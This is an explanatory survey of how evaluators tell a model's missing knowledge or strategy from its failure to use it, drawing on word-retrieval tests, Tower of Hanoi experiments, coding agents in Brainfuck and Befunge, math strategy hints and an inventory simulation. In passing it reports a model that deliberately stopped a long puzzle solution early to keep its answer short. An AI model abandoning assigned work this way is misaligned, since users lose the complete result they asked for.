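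A separate test offered the right word among four options, in four different orders. A model counted as recognizing the word if it chose correctly in at least three orders, and as failing to recognize it if it chose correctly in one or none. The researchers left out cases with exactly two correct choices. Among the words models had failed to name, recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

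The ratio depends on how many attempts the models get. With two attempts per word, the English ratio was 14.8 to 1, and it levelled off after about ten random samples. The extra attempts mostly recovered words the models could recognise, so some apparent failures of access were due to chance. Even 21 attempts missed some words the models could produce, since another 20 recovered about one in nine of the English failures.

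### Ruling out guesses

The models usually kept to one word, choosing it in at least three orders on 96% of the English failures. A model that picked its word at random would therefore choose correctly in three or more orders about a quarter of the time, compared with about 5% if it guessed afresh in each order. Xia and colleagues estimated the chance level by keeping the models' choices and shuffling which option counted as correct. In English it was 24.0%, against an actual recognition rate of 88.7%.

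Intelligent guessing is harder to rule out, because a model can choose the option that best fits the definition even if it could not have supplied the word itself. To measure this, the researchers replaced the right answer with a real word that nearly fit the definition. Models consistently chose this decoy in 28–41% of cases. When the right word was restored, they chose the right word 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Guessing from the definition could therefore explain a good part of the recognition, but probably not all of it.

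Xia and colleagues then made the recognition test harder, first by using wrong options with definitions close to the right one, and then by also requiring the model to define the word when shown it. They ran the full comparison on four of the models.

| What counted as recognized | English ratio | Chinese ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice among the original options | 10.0 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Correct choice among harder options | 5.0 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
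| Correct choice among harder options and a correct definition | 3.90 to 1 | 1.66 to 1 |
| The same, with all other cases counted as unrecognized | 1.70 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 |

The third row leaves out words that a model chose correctly but could not define, while the last row counts them as failures. The ratios in the last row mean that models passed both tests on about 63% of the English words they had failed to name and 39% of the Chinese ones. The original ratios greatly overstate how well the models knew these words, but even by the strictest count, the models knew many words in some form that they did not produce.

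### What the first letter recovers

The strongest evidence comes from a test without answer options. Xia and colleagues gave the models the first letter of each English word they had failed to name, or the first character of each Chinese word, and asked again. Since the models would have named some words on a second try anyway, the researchers compared the results with 20 new attempts without the hint.

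| Words produced in 20 new attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |

When the hint gave a wrong first letter, correct answers were less frequent than with no hint. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B was given the definition of "unilateralism" and answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When told that the word began with *u*, it answered correctly in all 20 samples.

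With the letter as a hint, the models recovered 49% of the English words they had failed to recognize, compared with 63% of those they had recognized. Failing a recognition test therefore does not show that a word is unavailable either. When asked to reason step by step without a hint, the models also recovered many English words but few Chinese ones.

The hint supplies part of what it tests, as does a lesson that explains a strategy from the beginning. A model might retrieve the word, or it might search its vocabulary for one that starts with *u* and fits the definition. In English, models produced the right word more often than a decoy that fitted the definition about equally well, which favours retrieval, but the comparison used 44 words and found no difference in Chinese. To settle the question, researchers would need to read the word from the model's internal activity before giving the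 hint. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tried a related approach on three small models, with mixed results when the models failed to name the word.

Asking a model whether it knows a word it failed to produce is also unreliable. Xia and colleagues let models report that they knew a word but could not retrieve it, and these reports did not distinguish words the models could recognize from words they could not.

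### What each answer supports

| Result | What an evaluator can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definition | The model can state the rule | Whether it can apply the rule |
| Correct definition, wrong application | The model fails this task in this form | Whether it lacks the concept, does not use it, or fails at another part of the task |
| Model rejects its own example | At least one of the two answers is wrong | Which one, and why |
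| No correct answer in many attempts | The answer is improbable under this prompt | Whether another prompt would bring it out |
| Correct choice among options | The model prefers the right answer to these alternatives | Whether it inferred the answer from the question, and whether it could produce it |
| More correct answers with a small hint than with a plain retry | The model can reach the answer with that help | How much of the answer the hint supplied |

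To predict whether an assistant will write the correct word for a user, an evaluator should measure free production, because the user will not supply four options to choose from. Recognition tests and hints are useful after a failure, when the developer must choose between teaching the model something new and changing the prompt so that the model uses what it already knows.

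## The Tower of Hanoi and other long procedures given in advance

With some puzzles, an experimenter can give the model the whole method, rather than a hint such as the answer's first letter, so that the model only has to carry it out. If the model still fails, the reason is probably not that it lacked a strategy. The best-known experiment of this kind used the Tower of Hanoi, and researchers soon disagreed about what its result meant.

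### A long puzzle with a simple rule

The puzzle has three pegs and several disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The usual solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of the same puzzle. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

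$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

A second rule produces the same moves without planning. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cyclic order, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. A player who knows the current position and the previous move can therefore work out the next move.

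### The collapse at eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the words and word fragments in which models read and write. A simulator then replayed each list of moves, accepting any legal route to the goal but failing any attempt that contained an illegal move.

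Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. Around that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly still far from their output limit.

To test the models with a strategy supplied, Shojaee and colleagues added the recursive solution to the prompt in pseudocode, a mixture of programming and ordinary language. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found this surprising, because following an algorithm should take much less computation than discovering one, and concluded that the models are limited in carrying out logical steps.

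The result was the same for Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces in a row must change ends, but it is weaker evidence. The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode only describes a search. The model has to try every possible move and back out of dead ends, so it still has to find the solution.

### Which objections affect the supplied-algorithm result

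The first prominent reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Two of the paper's objections hardly affect the result for models given the algorithm.

One objection concerns a third puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle can't be solved with more than five pairs if the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing those cases. The objection is correct, and they removed the unsolvable cases from their revised paper, noting that most models already failed with three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four.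 However, nobody had given the models an algorithm for this puzzle.

The limit on output cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, because 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks at about ten tokens per move. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply calculated that models would reach the limit at six or seven disks. It assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step, but readers pointed out that models do not do this. In the eight-disk puzzle, the models also typically made their first illegal move early, at around move 40 or 50 of 255.

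The remaining objections do apply when the model is given the algorithm. Models sometimes stop on purpose, and in one replication a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Giving a model the algorithm does not shorten the list of moves, so a model that gives up on long lists would give up with or without it. But stopping on purpose cannot explain illegal moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks when they asked for only a few moves at a time.

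Lawsen also objected to scoring that requires a perfect list of moves. A ten-disk solution runs to about 10,000 tokens, and a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time will get them all right in only 37% of attempts. An algorithm specifies which move to make but doesn't prevent slips. Printing the algorithm made little difference, as we would expect if slips caused the collapse.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. So at least one of the models that had collapsed could produce the algorithm unaided. Giving that model the algorithm was therefore as pointless as telling the children in Miller's memory study to look only at the six objects they were already looking at.

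Shojaee and colleagues answer that writing a program doesn't show whether a model can carry out the steps itself. They are right, and the program may also come from training data, since the puzzle is famous. But if the model already had the strategy available, it must have failed to carry it out.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing $H$ steps without error is $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

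$$p^H = s \quad \Rightarrow \quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. For even odds, $s$ is 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of solving 8 disks | Chance of solving 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 97% | 90% |

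When accuracy is already high, $H$ is close to $0.69/(1-p)$, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% has this effect, even though the two look almost the same on a short test.

Accumulated error can therefore produce a steep decline, but at a constant error rate the decline would be less steep than the one the Apple researchers observed. If "almost every time" means 95% for five disks, which take 31 moves, the same accuracy per move would solve eight disks about 66% of the time. Claude's rate for eight disks was near zero. Either the error rate rises as a run goes on, or something other than slips is involved.

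Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant rate fits such data poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up together until they cross a threshold. The probability of a correct answer to a task of length $c$ is

$$a = P\left(E_1^2 + \dots + E_q^2 < \tau^2\right), \quad E_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 c^2)$$

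where $q$ is the number of directions in which the model can go wrong, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\sigma$ sets the size of the errors. Because the errors grow with length, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops sharply. The formula fitted most of the results for three models on eight repetitive tasks, although it failed completely in one case. With two adjustable numbers for each model and task, a good fit does not prove the mechanism, but it does show that a sudden collapse can come from the gradual growth of small errors.

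### Supplying the knowledge as well

The Apple test supplied the algorithm but left the model to apply it over hundreds of moves. Sinha and colleagues designed a simpler task to measure execution alone. They gave the model a dictionary assigning numbers to 100 common words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is worth 5 and "cherry" 7, naming them in that order should produce 5 and then 12. Because the task supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only has to work out the next total.

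The tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which were not allowed to reason in writing. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, which implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the task requires no extra knowledge. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell over time when they had to keep a running total, and fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

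Accuracy per turn also declined as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varying how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduces their accuracy, while the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But for all of these models, more errors in the history meant lower accuracy at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Removing older turns from the model's view reduced the effect, whereas asking models to check their own answers gave mixed results.

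Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training rewards correct results, or because they no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the largest models failed to add more than about six numbers at once. Sinha and colleagues then looked for the longest list that each reasoning model could add correctly at least 80% of the time:

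| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean one mistake in almost 10,000 steps. That would be accurate enough to solve the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time, but adding numbers is easier than tracking three stacks of disks, and a model can add them in any order.

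### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. They made a fresh call to the model for each move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the rule about the smallest disk, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed that position to the next call.

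They also had the model answer each step several times until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by a margin of $k$ votes is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a single run of 1,048,575 moves would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of an error to about one in a billion per move, so a run solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The researchers also discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, since these were more often wrong.

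Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got single moves wrong. The error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased, so single moves are no harder in a larger puzzle. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 sampled moves in two separate runs and got none of them wrong both times, so most of its errors were random and a second attempt would correct them.

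Meyerson and colleagues' success does not show that a model can carry out the procedure in one continuous run. The surrounding program stored the position, and the prompt gave a rule that needs no memory, while the Apple pseudocode requires the model to keep track of unfinished subproblems. They did not test these changes separately from the voting.

One move took 18 votes to settle. The position listed each peg's disks from the bottom up, and in some answers the model mistook the first number on a peg, 14, for the top disk. The top disk was disk 2, so moving disk 13 onto that peg, as those answers did, was illegal. The right answer won this time, but voting can correct an error only if it is less common than the right answer.

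### Where voting stops working

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, reached that limit with Checker Jumping. Unlike the Apple researchers, they supplied the optimal strategy for this puzzle, and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the errors of OpenAI's o4-mini were spread fairly evenly over the moves. In Checker Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely, because the wrong answer usually gets the most votes.

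The results for GPT-5.2 show that this has little to do with length. LEAD, the paper's method, has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers differ, and combines predictions that start from neighbouring positions.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves needed | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
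| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Accumulated error cannot explain why a model failed every time at 255 moves but succeeded almost every time at 288. At some positions in the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 consistently misapplied a strategy that it applied correctly elsewhere. The difficult positions differed between models, so they are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. Looking ahead corrected most of these mistakes, so the model could apply the strategy at those positions under other conditions.

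These are the most recent detailed results with a supplied strategy, and GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting. The nearest evidence for newer models is *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 long computer-terminal tasks. The best of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 48% of them in October 2026. Many failed runs kept making progress for a long time without finishing. But the models had to plan these tasks themselves, so the score does not separate planning from execution.

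### Telling accumulated error from a wrong or abandoned procedure

An evaluator can give the model each position in the correct solution and ask several times for the next move. If the model is usually right and its mistakes vary between attempts, a full run probably fails because errors accumulate, and shorter runs from verified positions, or voting, should help. If the model keeps making the same wrong move at the same position, it is following a wrong rule there, and fixing that requires a different prompt, some lookahead or another model.

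This test can miss cases where a model abandons the procedure, because the model may make every move correctly when asked for it alone but stop early or stray from the procedure in a full run. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi together, most of the failed attempts contained no illegal moves. The models moved disks back and forth in a loop without getting closer to the goal.

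To detect this, the evaluator has to compare the moves with both the procedure and the rules of the puzzle. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B as correct up to move 22. On move 23 the model tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3 on the third peg, then made invalid moves until it declared the puzzle solved at move 63 of 127. In the recursive solution, disk 5 reaches the third peg on move 16 and disk 3 is on the first peg by move 22, so the model must have left the procedure before its first illegal move.

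The Apple simulator also checked only whether moves were legal, so we cannot tell from its records when a model stopped following the algorithm. Accumulated error, with early mistakes making later ones more likely, probably explains much of the collapse. It does not easily explain why Claude's first illegal move came before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten, and the model may have abandoned the procedure in some of those runs. Accumulating errors and abandoning the procedure are both failures of strategy use. The collapse was not a production deficiency, because supplying the algorithm did not help, or a utilization deficiency, because the algorithm always works when followed exactly.

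## Unfamiliar programming languages: written advice compared with working code

The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, but most advice leaves more to the recipient. Someone told to "write a script for that" may have been given the right approach but still has to write the script. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) measured how much this matters for coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands. They gave weaker agents a written account of a stronger agent's strategy, either alone or with working code.

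### Two deliberately awkward languages

The experiment used esoteric programming languages, which people design as curiosities and not for practical work. Brainfuck has eight commands and no variables. A program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. This fragment adds the second cell to the first:

`>[-<+>]<`

The first command moves the pointer right, to the second cell. The commands in brackets subtract one, move left, add one, and move right, repeating until the second cell reaches zero. The last command returns the pointer to the first cell. Adding two numbers that a user types is much harder. The number 128 arrives as three characters, and a total above 255 does not fit in one cell, so the program has to work digit by digit, as in addition on paper.

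In Befunge-98, `&&+.@` reads two whole numbers, adds them, prints the total and stops. The language is difficult because commands sit on a grid and arrows direct execution up, down, left or right, so one extra character can change the path through the rest of the program.

The problems are simple and come from the benchmark *EsoLang-Bench*. Sharma and Chopra (2026) found that the best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in the esoteric languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

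### Eighty problems in a row

In the agent experiment, each agent worked through the 80 problems in a fixed order, from repeating a line of text to finding a least common multiple. It had a short reference card for the language and could run its programs any number of times. It could submit up to three solutions per problem, and solved the problem only if one of them passed all six hidden tests. After each submission, the agent saw how many tests the solution had passed, but not the tests themselves. It could not go back to earlier problems, but it could reuse code from its saved files.

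GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 79 problems in Brainfuck and all 80 in Befunge-98. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 in each, while Kimi K2.5 solved 4 in Brainfuck and 5 in Befunge-98. The other three agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, later received the advice and the code. All six agents score within seven points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software.

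The working conditions greatly affected the results. In the earlier benchmark, GPT-5.4 solved at most 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. It could see error messages and revise its program up to five times, but it had no workspace for writing and running other programs.

### A program that writes the program

The strongest agents used the workspace to avoid writing Brainfuck by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two numbers, Opus first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. In Python, the agent could name each cell, let the program keep track of the pointer, and write an operation such as "copy this cell" once as a function. It reused these functions on later problems. Nothing in the instructions had suggested this strategy, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

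They then forbade it. They also tested whether the strategy depended on Python, by making the agents write their generators in other languages. These are the Brainfuck problems solved out of 80:

| Condition | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4, highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| No generator allowed | 27 | 29 |

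The strategy evidently accounted for much of the agents' success, but some of the drop under the ban on generators may have another cause. To enforce the ban, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line, so the agents also could not write scripts for testing or for checking their arithmetic. Even under the ban, both agents solved more than twice as many problems as Sonnet did with every tool available, so the strategy cannot explain the whole difference between strong and weak agents.

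### Advice, then code

Sharma and colleagues wrote the advice by condensing what Opus had done into a few pages. For Brainfuck, the advice was to treat Python as a compiler, a program that translates code into another language. It listed the functions to build and the unusual inputs to test. It also described how to store each number as a sign and a row of decimal digits, and how to carry and borrow. If a test failed, the agent was to correct the Python generator instead of patching the Brainfuck.

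In the library condition, agents received the same advice plus a folder of files. The Brainfuck folder held working Python code for managing cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, along with notes that Opus had written while solving the problems. It contained no solutions to the 80 problems.

| Problems solved of 80 | Unaided | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
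| Brainfuck: GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck: Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98: Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98: GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98: Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The scores with help are averages of two sessions. Each agent's score varied by no more than two problems when the unaided sessions were repeated, so GPT-5.4 mini's gains of three and four problems from advice may be real. They are still much smaller than the gains from the library. In Brainfuck, the library raised Sonnet's score to match Opus's.

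The advice may have slightly handicapped agents by telling them to test thoroughly before "the single hidden submission", although the rules allowed three. An agent that took this literally would have left two submissions unused on every problem. But the library condition began with the same text, so this wording cannot explain why the library helped so much more.

### Whether the agents followed the advice

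In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues report, without giving counts, that the weaker agents usually failed to implement the advised strategy robustly rather than rejecting it. An agent might write a generator that produced faulty code, leave out tests of unusual inputs, or patch the generated code by hand.

A production deficiency can't be the usual explanation, because the agents wrote generators when prompted and their scores hardly changed. If the strategy is just "write a generator", this is a utilization deficiency, because the agents used the strategy and gained almost nothing. But the written advice also told agents to test unusual inputs and to leave the generated code alone, so agents that skipped the tests or patched the code by hand followed only part of it. There is no evidence that Sonnet followed all of the advice and still gained nothing, as many of the children did with sorting.

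Counting the submissions that came from generators would settle how far each description applies. The researchers logged every file and command, and for Opus they list which early submissions came from a generator. The same list for Sonnet, with and without advice, would show whether the advice changed its behaviour. Sonnet may already have been writing generators unaided, in which case it would have learned little from the advice. Results in a third language, Whitespace, hint at this. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. According to the same paper, ordinary editing tends to corrupt them, so agents have to generate them, and Haiku solved 65 of 80. However, Sharma and colleagues also report that the ban on generators barely affected the two strongest agents in Whitespace, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents have to generate these programs.

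### Idea, know-how and execution

Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini mainly lacked the ability to build the code that the strategy needs, not the idea. An obvious objection is that the library also supplies knowledge. Someone who cannot build a bookcase from a description but can assemble one from a kit has received more than better instructions. At least three things are involved:

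| | In Brainfuck | Written advice | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Generate the program from Python | Supplied | Supplied |
| Know-how | Store numbers as digits, carry and borrow, reuse cells safely | Largely supplied, in words | Supplied in more detail, in code and notes |
| Execution | Write the functions correctly, combine them, test the result | Left to the agent | Functions supplied, the rest left to the agent |

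The objection has some force, because moving from advice to a library both adds know-how that a few pages of prose must leave out and does part of the execution. The advice already covered much of the know-how, so the finished functions probably account for most of the benefit in Brainfuck. To check, an evaluator could supply the notes without the code, or the code without the notes. A third version could describe every function in detailed pseudocode, which would supply nearly all the know-how but leave the programming to the agent.

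The Befunge-98 result fits this explanation less well. The only file in that folder was a simulator, a Python program that runs Befunge-98 code. It contained no functions for generating programs, and the agents could already run their code without limit. Yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with the simulator, compared with 15 with advice. The agent may have learned exactly how each command behaves from the simulator's source code, which would be know-how. Or it may have altered the simulator to watch a program run step by step, which would make it a better tool for finding mistakes. The paper does not report what the agents did with it. Sonnet had little to gain from the Befunge-98 advice, which described Opus's strategy, because it solved 64 problems unaided, as many as Opus.

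Neither form of help worked for Haiku. Sharma and colleagues say it could not combine the supplied parts into solutions, but they do not report how often it called the library, so Haiku may not have used it.

Written guidance often had little effect in other studies too, but code was not always better. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents 98 prepared guides to software tasks and found no detectable effect from 92 of them. But *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons agents had drawn from their own earlier tasks carried over better as text than as code. The Brainfuck library had an advantage over such lessons because a stronger agent had written it and because nearly every problem needed its operations.

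### Strategies that a model can carry out in mathematics

Whether advice helps also depends on the strategy it recommends, and a strategy that suits one solver may not suit another. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. They had a model extract three to five general strategies from each solution, such as "choose coordinates and turn the conditions into equations".

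They define a strategy's executability as the probability that a given model answers correctly when the prompt contains the strategy:

$$U(s \mid x) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{problem } x, \text{ strategy } s)$$

With the model, prompt and settings fixed, the model had three attempts at each pair of problem and strategy. If $k$ answers were correct, the estimated chance of a correct answer is $(k+1)/5$. This ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so three attempts are never treated as showing certain success or failure. Repeating some of the tests with 20 attempts changed about 7% of the pairs from executable to not executable or the reverse.

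The formula does not subtract the model's success rate without the strategy. If a model already solves an easy problem 90% of the time, almost any harmless hint will get a high score. This doesn't affect the ranking of strategies for a single problem, because the unaided rate is the same for all of them. Across different problems, though, a high score may only mean that the problems were easy. To find out whether a strategy helps, an evaluator should measure the difference between the success rates with and without it.

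Human and model solutions differed most in geometry. People tended to look for structure, for instance by adding a line that reveals two similar triangles, while models more often set up coordinates and calculated. But the most common strategies in correct solutions did not always work best as advice. Two small models did better with case analysis and coordinates when the advice came from models' solutions, and better with similar triangles and prime factorization when it came from people's. Liang and colleagues suggest that human strategies help when the hard part is finding the right way to see the problem, and models' strategies help when the hard part is a long calculation.

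They then built a system that predicts executability for a new problem and puts up to five of the most promising strategies in the prompt. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition, Qwen3-8B gave these results:

| Guidance | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Strategies chosen by similarity to the problem (best of three methods) | 68.7% |
| Strategies from models' solutions | 69.3% |
| Strategies from people's solutions | 70.7% |
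| Strategies chosen by predicted executability | 74.0% |

The competition has 30 problems, so the full gain is two more solved per run. Gains on the two other problem sets were about five points each. Choosing strategies by similarity alone gained barely a point.

The difference between how often strategies appear and how well they work as advice was smaller in stronger models, but GPT-5.1, the strongest tested, still showed it. This is not necessarily a weakness, because even a solver that could carry out every strategy equally well would use some more often than others, and so would show a difference by this measure.

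A correct answer also does not prove that the model followed the advice. Liang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1 check solutions to 100 problems and classify whether the solver executed the strategy correctly, attempted it incorrectly, only mentioned it, or did not use it. Correct solutions were more likely than incorrect ones to contain at least one correctly executed strategy. The Brainfuck experiment lacked categories like these. However, the prompt counts a strategy as correctly executed only if it contributes to the solution. That requirement would have to change for the categories to reveal a utilization deficiency, because it tends to rule out cases where a model executes a strategy correctly but does not benefit from it.

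## A simulated stockroom scored against a player with the same information

Warehouse orders are harder to judge than answers to mathematics problems, because a sensible order can still turn out badly if demand falls the following week. Researchers can judge them by comparing a model's spending with what a good player would have spent given the same information. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) does this for four language models that managed a simulated importer's stock.

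### Twenty-six weekly orders

The model runs the stockroom for 26 weeks and tries to minimize the total cost. It starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks through the Suez Canal, or $6 and four weeks around the Cape of Good Hope. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, but the model can fly in only 20 units a week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

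Six hidden conditions affect the business: demand, the reliability of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the canal. Each moves at random between a normal state and one or more stressed ones. The model sees only weekly signs, such as sales, waiting times at the port and the number of ships passing through the canal. Most of these are noisy, and two are designed to mislead. The supplier's scorecard is one grade too high, and canal traffic collapses the same way in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

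The model must write a rationale with every order. Its instructions explain the rules and costs but give no advice on strategy. The model's actions don't change the hidden conditions, so a single number, the seed, fixes all 26 weeks of events in advance. Different players can therefore face the same events. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds, excluding those where good decisions would have made little difference.

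### A reference policy that has to guess too

The easiest way to compute a good score is to let the reference policy read the hidden values. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a supermarket that models ran for up to 180 simulated days. Its reference policy read each supplier's true quality and the true effect of each news story, while the models saw only prices, return rates, customer ratings and the text of the news. The policy finished with a net worth of 131,510, and the best model, GPT-5.5, finished with 24,351. Part of that gap arose because the models did not know which suppliers were good, and part because they chose badly even when they knew enough. We cannot tell how large each part is when the reference policy has information that the models lack.

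The reference policy in STOCKTAKE receives the same weekly signs as the model and has to infer the hidden conditions from them. It uses a Bayes filter, a calculation that keeps a probability for every possible state and revises it each week. The new probability that a condition is in state $x$ is

$$b_t(x) \propto Q(y_t \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x \mid x')\, b_{t-1}(x')$$

The sum predicts this week's state from last week's probabilities, $b_{t-1}$, and the chance $P$ of moving from one state to another. The factor $Q$ then corrects the prediction according to how likely this week's sign, $y_t$, is in each state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that the result summarizes everything known about the state. The calculation can be exact here because the six conditions change independently and each has only a few states.

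Suppose the canal is in its "watch" state, which leads to a real closure with probability 0.5 and a false alarm with probability 0.2. If traffic then collapses, the filter calculates the chance of a real closure as 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. If traffic is still down a week later, the closure is almost certainly real, because false alarms last only one week.

These probabilities do not determine what to order, so the reference policy simulates about 200 possible futures, estimates the cost of each action on a short list across them, and chooses the cheapest. Deb and Krishnan ran the policy 20 times on each seed and averaged the costs.

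At the bottom of the scale they put a textbook rule that ignores every sign of trouble. Each week it orders enough to bring the stock, including units in transit, back up to about 93 units. The skill score places the model's total cost between the two policies:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

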